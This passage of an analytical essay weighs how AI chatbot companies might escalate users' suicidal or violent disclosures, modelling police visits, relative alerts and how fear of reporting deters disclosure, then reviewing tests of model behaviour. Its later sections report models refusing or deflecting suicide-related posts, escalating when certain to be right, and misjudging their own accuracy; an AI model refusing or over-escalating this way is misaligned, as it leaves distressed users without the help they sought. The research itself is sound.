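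A chatbot's borderline cases also differ from the patients in both studies, who had all reached a hospital or clinic alive, usually after somebody had seen worrying behaviour. The studies therefore leave out people who have taken an overdose alone at home. Sending an ambulance helps them if it arrives in time, whether or not a psychiatric stay helps afterwards. The studies also leave out users whose only sign of danger is one ambiguous sentence.

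Emanuel and colleagues came closer to that second case by estimating the effect of being brought in for evaluation at all. The hotline's officials also differ, with some approving 73% of calls and others 95%. The researchers found no significant effect on deaths or violent-crime charges. The estimates pointed towards harm but were far too imprecise to provide a value of *e* for a police visit.

### Police visits and unrequested ambulances

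Police often respond to mental health crises, but exactly how often is hard to say. According to *Who you gonna call?* (2026), police in New South Wales attend an event involving mental health every nine minutes, or about 58,000 times a year. *A trans-disciplinary approach to assessing police responses to mental heath crisis* (2025) reports estimates from North America and Europe that range from 1% to 30% of all police contacts.

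The most serious harm, being shot by police, is better documented. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on 10,615 people whom American police shot and injured or killed between 2015 and 2020. The encounter began as a wellbeing check, a visit to find out whether somebody is safe, for 156 of them, and as a call about a suicidal or behavioural health crisis for another 631. These two groups together average about 131 people a year.

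Ward and colleagues didn't count the visits that ended without a shooting, so the risk per visit can't be calculated from their data. If American police made a million such visits a year, about one in 7,600 would end with an officer shooting someone, compared with about one in 38,000 if they made five million.

Even at the higher of these rates, shootings would add little to the average harm from a visit. If every shooting were fatal, the expected loss from shootings would be about 0.13 units, compared with the 50 assumed for a dispatch. Most of the 50 would have to come from more common harms, such as fear, rough handling, lost earnings and hospital bills. The shooting data don't measure these harms or show how many people the officers found in time.

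The danger is also greater for some people than for others. Ward and colleagues found signs of mental illness or substance use in 2,454 of the shootings. About 55% of the people shot in these cases had a gun or a replica, and 25% had a knife. Police descriptions or news reports mentioned violence or threats towards others in 81% of cases, but 10% of the people showed only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. A clinician or other non-police responder was present in 1% of cases. A user who tells a chatbot that he has a gun beside him is therefore probably more likely than the average person to be harmed in a police visit, and also more likely to harm himself.

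Hotlines can also send help that the caller doesn't want. *Characteristics and Risk of Adverse Mental Health Events* describes an overdose hotline whose staff recorded 28 adverse mental health events between December 2020 and April 2023. First responders went out eight times. In four cases the caller refused an ambulance and staff kept helping by telephone. One caller, who had mistaken a panic attack for an overdose, firmly refused, so the operator took down an address and a list of medications and stayed on the line until the caller felt safe.

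Keeping an address ready while continuing to talk is a useful intermediate step, because it speeds up a later dispatch without committing anyone to it. But 28 events cannot show whether sending responders saved lives. To estimate the effect of unrequested dispatch, a crisis line would need to separate ambulances callers asked for from those they refused, then compare the outcomes with those of similar callers who received no visit.

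### Milder steps

*When Should My Suicidal Patient Go to the Hospital?* (Knapp, 2024) argues that clinicians can now treat almost all suicidal patients effectively outside hospital, and cites reviews in which outpatient interventions substantially reduced the risk of an attempt. One such intervention is the safety plan, which the earlier model of primary care combined with telephone calls.

Follow-up contact has a mixed record. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Czyz and colleagues in which adolescents in psychiatric hospital all made a safety plan and some also received supportive text messages. The texts reduced the intensity of suicidal urges and had a small effect on suicidal behaviour. Additional telephone calls had no effect on attempts or behaviour. Because every participant had a safety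 plan, the trial did not test the effect of the plan itself.

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto reported decades ago that sending former patients caring letters lowered their suicide rate. Luxton and colleagues tried an email version, sending American service members and veterans 13 personal messages over two years. According to van Gelderen and colleagues, the emails made no significant difference to reported attempts or psychiatric readmissions.

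Emails may still be useful despite such a result. If an email has a downside of 0.1 units and the recipient has a 1.8% chance of dying, it needs to avert only about 0.6% of that risk to be worth sending. A trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect an effect that small.

There are more studies of crisis lines, but most measure short-term distress. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) found nine studies of telephone lifelines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. Several compared callers' distress before and after the conversation. People tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway, so these comparisons probably overstate the benefit.

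*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a 2020 systematic review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, found limited evidence that gave initial support to crisis lines. It recommended that the lines contact callers again afterwards. That could matter because some callers remain at risk. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a Chinese study, followed 1,656 young people who had rung a suicide hotline, and 16.8% of them carried out a suicidal act within 12 months. The study had no comparison group, so the hotline may still have prevented many other suicidal acts. The callers whom researchers could not reach had more often reported high suicidal intent, which suggests that the true figure was higher.

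These studies also cover only people who called. The expected benefit of a chatbot displaying a phone number is the benefit of a call multiplied by the share of users who make one. If a call averted 20% of the harm and one user in ten called, displaying the number would avert 2%, the value assumed in the earlier table.

### Alerting a relative or chosen contact

The overdose hotline can also call on a designated contact. In ten of its 28 events, someone had to go to the caller in person. First responders went to eight of them, so a contact apparently dealt with the other two. Two cases are almost no evidence of how much harm an alert prevents. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues is only indirect evidence, because its users decided for themselves whether to contact someone they trusted after an AI suggested it.

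An alert may also lead to a stronger escalation than the company intended. In Allegheny County, friends and relatives made almost half of the referrals for involuntary evaluation. Officials approved 84% of the calls they received, and police then took the person to hospital. Doctors hospitalised 78% of the people in the study. If those rates apply to relatives' calls, about two thirds of those calls end in involuntary hospitalisation. Emanuel and colleagues also heard many accounts of patients who, after a bad experience in hospital, cut ties or tried to cut ties with the person who had referred them.

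An official may reject a call from someone who did not personally see or hear the worrying behaviour, so the man's sister would probably have to speak to him before she could have him evaluated. That conversation might reveal that he is only changing jobs. But if relatives still made a successful call after 20% of alerts, police would take the user to hospital each time, and about 16% of alerts would end in an involuntary stay. The harm from an alert, *c*, has to include those hospital stays, even if the company never contacts the police.

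## How the prospect of being reported changes what people disclose

If a chatbot alerts a man's sister and police then take him to hospital, people who hear about it may tell the chatbot less. An escalation can therefore harm many people besides the one reported. This effect is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave no record of what they withheld.

### How much disclosure a policy can afford to lose

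Suppose 100 people in equal danger know how a chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts. If it offers only supportive conversation, 60 of them disclose, and the support averts 5% of the harm those 60 face, or 3% of the whole group's harm. Escalating every disclosure instead would avert 15% of the harm that disclosers face but would lead some people to keep quiet. Escalation would avert more harm overall only if more than 20 people still disclosed, because averting 15% of the harm faced by 20 people also averts 3% of the group's harm.

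More generally, let *d*₀ be the share who disclose when they expect support, and *d*₁ the share who disclose when they expect escalation. If the two responses avert fractions *e*₀ and *e*₁ of the harm, escalation is better when

*d*₁ > *d*₀ × *e*₀ / *e*₁

If escalation averts only 7%, the break-even point rises to about 43%. The table compares the share of the group's harm that escalation would avert with the 3.0% that support would avert.

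| Share who disclose | If escalation averts 15% | If escalation averts 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| 43% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

On the same figures, escalating one person's disclosure averts an extra 10% of that person's harm, beyond the 5% that support would avert. Each person deterred from disclosing loses that 5%. Escalation therefore does more harm than good if it deters more than two people for each person escalated. If escalation averts only 7% in total, 2% more than support, the limit falls to two people deterred for every five escalated.

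Harm from the escalation itself raises the break-even point. If that harm cancelled a third of the benefit, leaving a net 10%, disclosure would have to stay above 30%. The break-even point also depends on who stops disclosing. If those who still disclose face only half the average danger, 40 people must disclose to break even, instead of 20. If those who stop were in little danger, or confide in a friend instead, the policy loses less.

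### The commitment problem

A reviewer reading a disclosure sees only someone who has already spoken, so the reviewer's choice can't affect whether that person discloses. Escalating averts 15% of the harm and support averts 5%, so escalating looks right. The same reasoning applies to every later disclosure, even if the resulting policy cuts disclosure to 10% and averts half as much harm in total as support would.

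Economists call this time inconsistency. The best rule to announce in advance is one the decision-maker will want to break once people have relied on it. A government with a policy of refusing ransoms faces the same problem once kidnappers take a hostage.

To keep disclosure high, a company has to convince users that it won't escalate. It can publish a narrow rule and forbid reviewers to go beyond it, or avoid collecting the names and addresses that a report requires. Either way, it will sometimes do nothing more for a person whom an escalation might have saved. After such a death, people can see from the chat log what the company knew, and the pressure to abandon the rule will be great. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for the company's silence. When people die having typed nothing because they feared a report, there is no record of the danger, so nobody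 can demand an apology.

In the model, if the escalation policy were secret, disclosure would stay at 60% and escalation would avert 9% of the harm. This depends on people not knowing about the policy, but those reported find out when a relative rings or the police arrive, and some of them tell others. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analysed 90 TikTok posts and classed 31 as presenting disclosure as punitive. Nine described hospitalisation after someone had been honest.

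Suppose the secret lasts a year. Disclosure then drops to 15% and stays there even if the company stops escalating, because users no longer believe its promises. During the secret year, the policy averts 9% of the group's harm instead of 3%. In each later year, support averts only 0.75% instead of 3%, so the losses exceed the original gain before the end of the third year after the secret comes out. If the secret lasted ten years, the losses would take much longer to exceed the gain, so this argument depends on how soon cases come to light. The objection that users never had a chance to consent applies however long the secret lasts.

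### Why therapy clients hide suicidal thoughts

Many therapy clients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what would happen if they disclosed them. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) cites a survey of 547 therapy clients in which 31% said they had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2018), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 clients who had concealed such thoughts why they did so. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even if they disclosed only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

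The 70% applies only to these 66 clients, all of whom had concealed suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't show how many suicidal people overall stay silent because they fear hospital. Blanchard, who studied a similar group of 107 concealers, also notes that an unknown proportion were at mild risk. A policy that silences people at mild risk does less harm than one that silences people close to an attempt.

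Exaggerated fears can make a restrained policy perform badly. Suppose a company escalates only the tenth of disclosers who seem to be in most danger, and they face 40% of the harm that all disclosers face. Escalating them and supporting everyone else averts 9% of disclosers' harm, so the policy matches support alone if 33% of the group disclose. If users wrongly believe that the company reports everybody, and only 25% disclose, the policy averts 2.25% of the group's harm, compared with 3% for support with no escalation. Escalating everyone would avert 3.75%, because it would deter no more people than the false belief already does.

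Even talk of hospital may deter people from disclosing suicidal feelings. Psychiatric News (2018) describes research by Richards and colleagues on why patients hid these feelings. Participants said that perceived overreactions, particularly mentions of psychiatric hospitalisation, could damage their trust in the health system. They wanted doctors to listen and show concern without judging them.

Some people would hide suicidal thoughts even without the threat of being hospitalized. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two American samples of 2,011 and 2,499 people. In each, about 37% of those who had experienced suicidal thoughts had withheld them from a clinician. More than 70% of the people who withheld information gave embarrassment as a reason. This group also includes people who hid depression, abuse or sexual assault, which may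 be why embarrassment ranks higher than in Blanchard and Farber's study. People may find it less embarrassing to talk to an AI than to a doctor, but that advantage disappears if the AI then tells a relative.

### Mandatory reporting and partner violence

American mandatory reporting laws require certain people to tell the authorities about suspected abuse, often whether or not the victim agrees. In 18 states and Puerto Rico, every adult must report suspected child abuse, which in many places includes a child's exposure to violence between parents. A victim of partner violence can therefore set off a report by confiding in a friend.

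*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 2,462 survivors waiting to chat with an American domestic violence hotline in 2015. Of these, 35% had at some time avoided asking someone for help for fear that the person would have to report them. They feared that the police would arrest their partner, that their partner would retaliate, or that the authorities would take their children.

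Of the 341 survivors who had been warned about the duty to report, 60.7% changed what they shared because of the warning. About a third of those who explained the change withheld or misrepresented what had happened, and 22.7% stopped seeking help from that person or from anyone. Only 2.5% told everything in order to trigger a report.

These answers depend on memory, but they are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question because they describe past behaviour. If a reporting policy stopped 35% of the people who would otherwise disclose from doing so, disclosure in the model would fall from 60% to 39%. Escalation would still be the better policy if it averted 15% of the harm, but not if it averted 7%. The true loss could be smaller, because the 35% includes anyone who ever avoided confiding in even one person, and many of them may have confided in someone else. It could also be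 larger, because the survey missed everyone too afraid to contact a hotline.

Somebody had reported the disclosures of 8.2% of respondents, and Lippy and colleagues also asked this group what happened next. In the group, 51.2% said the report made things much worse and 1.8% said much better. Some said their partner became more violent, and others lost custody of their children.

Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025), in *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, found nearly the opposite in Norway. Of 39 victims whose cases professionals had reported, 64% agreed they were better off overall and 13% disagreed. Consent may explain part of the difference, since 33 of the 39 had agreed to at least one report. Recruitment probably explains some of it too. The researchers recruited victims through shelters, the police and treatment services, and nearly all of them had left the violent relationship.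 Lippy and colleagues' respondents were still looking for help, so their sample would have missed people whose problems a report had solved.

Reporting can help most of the people whose cases are reported, while the prospect of a report can deter others from seeking help. Vølstad and colleagues describe two Kentucky studies that illustrate this. In one, 75% of 24 participants said they were better off after a report. In the other, 63.6% of 388 people recruited from shelters said they would have been less likely to see a doctor or nurse if they had known about the duty to report. Only 39.4% said the same about a domestic violence programme. People may find a report less threatening when it comes from a service that exists to protect them, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't known as that kind of service.

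Young people have another reason to keep quiet, which is that a report may reach their parents. *It Would've Been So Beautiful* describes interviews with 21 adolescent survivors of assault. Mandatory reporting had deterred, or would have deterred, 18 of them from seeking formal help. They did not want the police or their parents involved, and they feared losing control over what happened next. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

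### An experiment with promises of confidentiality

In a survey, people who know about a reporting rule may differ in many other ways from people who don't. Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to the doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and didn't mention confidentiality in the third.

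Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drug use or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The promises also raised the share willing to seek care in the future from 53% to 67%.

The comparison between the two promises is closer to the choice a chatbot company faces. After the complete promise, 72% of students were willing to return to the doctor, compared with 62% after the promise with exceptions, a relative fall of 14%. A similar relative fall in the model would reduce disclosure from 60% to about 52%, still above both break-even points. However, the students may have assumed that the exceptions would never apply to them. A policy of escalating every disclosure could deter far more people.

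The promise with exceptions still appears to have done better than no promise, after which 53% of the students were willing to return. A company may therefore gain more by stating its exceptions than by avoiding the subject. But the students were answering an anonymous questionnaire about a doctor on a tape, and none had to reveal anything.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police and recommended committing Poddar to hospital. The police detained him, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff. According to Ginsberg (2006), in *Therapists Behaving Badly*, Poddar never returned to therapy, and that October he killed her.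 The escalation didn't go far enough to protect Tarasoff, and it may have caused Poddar to stop treatment.

Her parents sued, arguing that somebody should have warned her and that the failed attempt to commit Poddar had deterred him from returning to therapy. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to warn people their patients endanger. After rehearing the case in 1976, it widened this to a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. One dissenting judge predicted that the ruling would have a devastating effect on mental health care.

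Other states adopted versions of the duty at different times, and some only permitted warnings. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used these differences as a natural experiment to test whether homicide rates changed after states introduced a mandatory duty. Edwards estimated that the duty raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%, and suggested that patients might have avoided treatment that would have prevented violence.

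The study measures deaths instead of opinions, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. It implies that a state of ten million people would have about 800 homicides a year without the duty and 840 with it. Even if therapy could have prevented half of the killings by patients who stayed away because of the law, the law would have had to drive 80 future killers away from therapy every year to cause the 40 extra deaths.

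Researchers also disagree about which states have a mandatory duty. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) reports that Edwards counted 33, while an earlier survey by Herbert and colleagues counted 27. Edwards included states where a court had said only that it was prepared to impose the duty in a suitable case. Classifying those states differently could change the estimate. The paper adds that in the first two decades after the ruling, many therapists misunderstood their own state's law. It is unclear how patients, who probably knew even less, could have responded to differences between states.

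Homicide rates also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, by different amounts in different states, and legislators may have introduced the duty because violence was already increasing. Edwards reports that the result held when the model changed and in tests designed to expose a spurious effect. These checks make it less likely that either factor explains the result, but they cannot rule it out.

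If the effect is real, it may have come from changes in therapists' behavior rather than patients'. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010) reposts the abstract of an early draft in which Edwards argued that the duty gives therapists an incentive not to see the most dangerous patients. Ginsberg cites contrary evidence from a 1993 study in which Rosenhan and colleagues concluded that therapists had begun to ask about violence more thoroughly instead of avoiding the subject. A chatbot company would do the equivalent of turning patients away if it trained its model to end any conversation about violence. Users would then lose the chance to disclose, even if no reporting policy had frightened them.

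### What chatbot users say they want

In the survey described earlier, Varadarajan and colleagues found that the preference for crisis resources or a handoff weakened as participants' risk rose. The preference score is the average rank of three replies that kept the user engaged with the AI minus the average rank of three that offered resources or a handoff, so it can range from −3 to +3. The average was almost zero among people with two or more markers of risk, which suggests that they were indifferent between the two kinds of reply rather than opposed to resources or a handoff. The score also groups offers of a crisis number, which a user can ignore, with offers of an immediate connection to a human. It does not measure how participants would react to the prospect of being reported.

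Only 5.9% of participants gave distrust or fear of the care system as their most important reason for confiding in an AI, although about a fifth feared the consequences of telling a professional. Interpersonal reasons, such as not wanting to burden someone, were most important for 49.0%. If the man with the resignation letter is talking to a chatbot to avoid worrying his sister, he may fear an alert to her more than a call to a stranger.

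On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the importance of transparency about the limits of privacy at 4.34 on average, above crisis detection at 4.16 and emotional warmth at 3.99.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, ran an experiment with 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant rated how four of nine privacy controls would each change their willingness to use a chatbot for conversations about anxiety, depression or relationship trouble. The table compares some of the controls with the option to delete a conversation. An odds ratio below 1 means participants were less likely to give the control a high rating than deletion.

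| Privacy control | Odds ratio for willingness |
|---|---|
| Delete account and all data | 1.07 (no significant difference) |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71 (no significant difference) |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 |
| Opt out of model training | 0.31 |
| Process messages on the user's own device | 0.25 |

Processing messages on the user's own device came last, although it could keep messages from reaching the company. Many participants didn't understand it, and 59 participants doubted that any control would give them meaningful protection. A promise not to report users could fail for the same reasons.

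The results also suggest a conflict between protecting privacy and being able to send help. For 110 participants, protection meant that nobody could identify them. One feared that too much honesty about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". A company cannot send an ambulance to somebody it cannot locate, but users may disclose less if it asks for their name and address in advance.

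Neither study observed real disclosures, and Kwesi and colleagues did not test a reporting policy. Because they measured every control against deletion, their results don't show how many more people would disclose if a control were available. People may say more in the moment than they intend to. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), 21 chatbot users described sharing more sensitive information than they otherwise would have because the chatbot was helpful and understood them in detail. However, Kwesi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of online privacy that found no significant difference between what people intended to do and what they did. Stated preferences may therefore be a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect, but they cannot supply a value for *d*₁.

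### When escalation encourages disclosure

Some people disclose because they want somebody to act. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed about 510 young people about why they would or wouldn't tell a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts. Wanting help to manage the thoughts was a reason to disclose for 29.8%, and believing that a professional could help was a reason for 24.4%. Doubts about confidentiality were a reason not to disclose for 25.9%. A company that promised never to escalate might reassure people who doubt confidentiality but give those who want help less reason to disclose.

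Blanchard describes some behavioural evidence from a study of 355 clients at a college counselling centre, in which 13.8% denied suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire but admitted them when a counsellor carried out a full assessment. Facing a person who could take action did not stop these clients from disclosing, and the counsellor's direct questions may have helped.

Whether people can predict what will trigger escalation may matter as much as where the threshold is set. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat military-affiliated clients say they explain in advance what would lead them to recommend hospital, and that suicidal thoughts alone usually would not. They also promise to discuss any such recommendation with the client first. This addresses the exaggerated fears that Blanchard and Farber found, but the clinicians' belief that it works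 is not a test of its effect.

Johnson and colleagues cite similar evidence on warnings to potential victims. Therapists reported that a warning improved their relationship with the patient or left it unchanged if they had discussed it with the patient first, but damaged the relationship if they had not. However, therapists may have chosen to discuss the warning with their more cooperative patients, with whom the relationship was more likely to survive anyway.

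Letting users choose whether to be escalated could avoid much of the trade-off. Suppose a quarter of disclosers in the model accept escalation and the rest receive support. If 60% of people still disclose, the policy averts 4.5% of the group's harm, compared with 3% for support alone. Escalating everyone who discloses would avert as much only if at least 30% of people still disclosed. If the option of getting help raised disclosure to 65%, the policy would avert 4.9%.

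Consent also makes the commitment problem easier. The company doesn't have to promise inaction to people who want help, and those who don't want it can hold the company to a clear rule. The man with the letter might agree to let the company alert his sister but not call the police.

The approach fails when the user can't choose or when the danger is to someone else. A person who has taken an overdose may lose consciousness before answering, although an earlier agreement could cover that case. Someone planning a murder is unlikely to agree to a warning, and the intended victim has a claim to protection regardless of the user's consent. A company that wants to act in such cases needs to state an exception in advance. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, exceptions made some students less willing to return to the doctor, but most were still willing.

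## How AI models escalate in controlled tests

Users are affected by the threshold a model applies in practice, which may differ from the company's written escalation rule. Researchers estimate this threshold by giving models scripted cases that vary in danger, wording or the likelihood that the model is right.

### Handing over when in doubt

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences. For each case, the model saw how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Under their rule, a model should escalate when the chance that its prediction is right falls below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If an error costs four times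 as much as the person's time, that threshold is 75%.

In the basic version of the test, nobody told the models how bad an error or a handover would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rates and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. Under their rule, a threshold of *t* is right if an error is 1/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a handover. The last column of the table gives this ratio.

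| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

According to the fitted lines, the last two models would escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right, which no cost ratio can justify. Thresholds did not vary consistently with model size. The larger GPT-5 model had a lower threshold than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model had a higher one. The figures are rough because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

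The researchers also withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, even though its average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%.

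Telling a model how bad errors were relative to handovers helped most when it could also reason before answering. When an error counted as four times as bad as a handover, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62% of cases with neither aid, 64% when the prompt stated this weighting, 62% when the model could reason at length, and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that used the accuracy figure to calculate the expected cost. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which its training had left out. But when they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate the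 probability the rule needs, and nobody can supply that probability for the man with the resignation letter.

*LLM Performance Predictors*, most of whose authors work for the company Zefr, describes a way to estimate whether a language model's content moderation decisions are right. A second, much simpler model makes the estimate using the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence and two special answers it can give. One means that the evidence is inconclusive, and a company could send these cases to a senior reviewer. The other means that the moderation policy doesn't cover the case, and the company could use these cases to improve its policy.

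On about 900 text decisions by GPT-4o mini, this method escalated 148 cases, compared with 331 for the best simple measure of uncertainty. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38. But the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving the error out of the losses and then subtracting it from them. The test contained 150 errors worth $127 in total, and a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The published figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 of the errors, which puts the corrected total at around $120, hardly less than the $127 cost of never escalating.

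That is roughly what the threshold rule predicts. When a review is counted as 64% as bad as an error, it is worthwhile only for decisions with less than a 36% chance of being right. The method still needed half as many reviews as the best simple measure, but on a harder set of videos it helped several models little or not at all.

### Crisis referrals and what happens after a refusal

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act on them. If the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, and kept declining for as long as the recommendations continued, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

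Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Even the mildest disclosure was above every chatbot's threshold for a referral. The test cannot show how low those thresholds were because it included no harmless conversations, so a chatbot that gave a crisis number to everyone who mentioned feeling tired would have done just as well.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The table shows results for five of the chatbots.

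| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the subject changed | Asked about safety in replies to refusals | Asked about safety after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
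| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 22.7% |

The first two columns are shares of conversations and the last two are shares of replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral at once, asked about safety in every reply to a refusal, and usually returned to the referral later. Chatbots that gave up on the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Chatbots urged the user to seek outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of those replies.

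Severity made a modest difference. The chatbots persisted through an average of 3.0 refusals after a wish to be dead and 4.3 after a statement of intent. They raised the referral again after the change of subject in 40% of conversations in the first case and 68% in the second. In all five product lines for which Nepal and colleagues tested two versions, the newer version persisted less. The average fell by about half in both OpenAI lines and was already close to zero in both Claude lines.

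Lower persistence is not necessarily worse, and Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. In the earlier table of thresholds, giving a crisis number was worthwhile if the probability of death was above 0.5%. If repeating the number to someone who has just refused it averts a tenth as much harm, the threshold for repeating it is 5%. Few people who say they wish they were dead would have a risk that high, but someone who says "today is my last day on earth" might. On these figures, persistence should depend far more on severity than on which chatbot is used, which is the reverse of what the test found.

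In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model, became less likely to invite fictional clients to keep talking as conversations went on. Forty-three clinicians and trainees played the clients, who revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one per message. Because risk rose as the conversation got longer, the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

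### Recognising danger and responding to it

Some models sometimes refuse to discuss suicidal thoughts. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another language model checked each reply for refusal and for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Without any guidance, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the data set, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 10% to 19%. Most of the other models almost never did.

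The researchers then added labels describing the suicidal themes that a classifier had found in Reddit posts. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Faults became significantly more common in four of the eight models and significantly less common in none. The effects were more mixed on the other data sets, which had simpler labels. Some of the inaccurate replies recommended irrelevant services or inappropriate escalation.

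Instructions on how to respond worked much better. Clinicians helped write a protocol with three levels of concern, each with its own advice on acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and suggesting support. The protocol significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the protocol and the labels, between 2% and 7% of replies had a fault.

Goel and colleagues also examined activity inside two of the smaller models. One pattern accompanied refusals of harmful requests in general. Suppressing it almost eliminated explicit refusals to discuss suicidal thoughts, but faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons. A company that improves its classifier, or trains its model to refuse less, may therefore still get the wrong response to a correctly recognised disclosure. The size of the protocol's benefit is less certain, because its instructions included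 some of the behaviour that raised scores, and a language model did the scoring.

### Clinicians' ratings of proportionality

Areias and colleagues had psychologists judge the replies instead. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, a digital health company, and they were testing a system they had built. When their classifier and reasoning model agree that a user may be in danger, the system gives the chatbot a safety protocol to follow. The researchers generated each risky conversation with and without the protocol, with identical messages before the first confirmed flag. The psychologists did not know that there were two versions. They rated each response as proper escalation, under-escalation, over-escalation or no escalation.

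With the system on, the estimated probability of proper escalation rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Nearly all the improvement came from less under-escalation, which fell from 31.5% to 6.2% for GPT-5-chat and from 63.9% to 4.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Over-escalation rose slightly, to 5.2% for GPT-5-chat and 8.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

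The psychologists agreed only moderately about what was proportionate, scoring 0.43 on a subset of 74 conversations, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement could not easily produce such a large fall in under-escalation, but it makes a single rating a poor guide to whether a particular reply was right.

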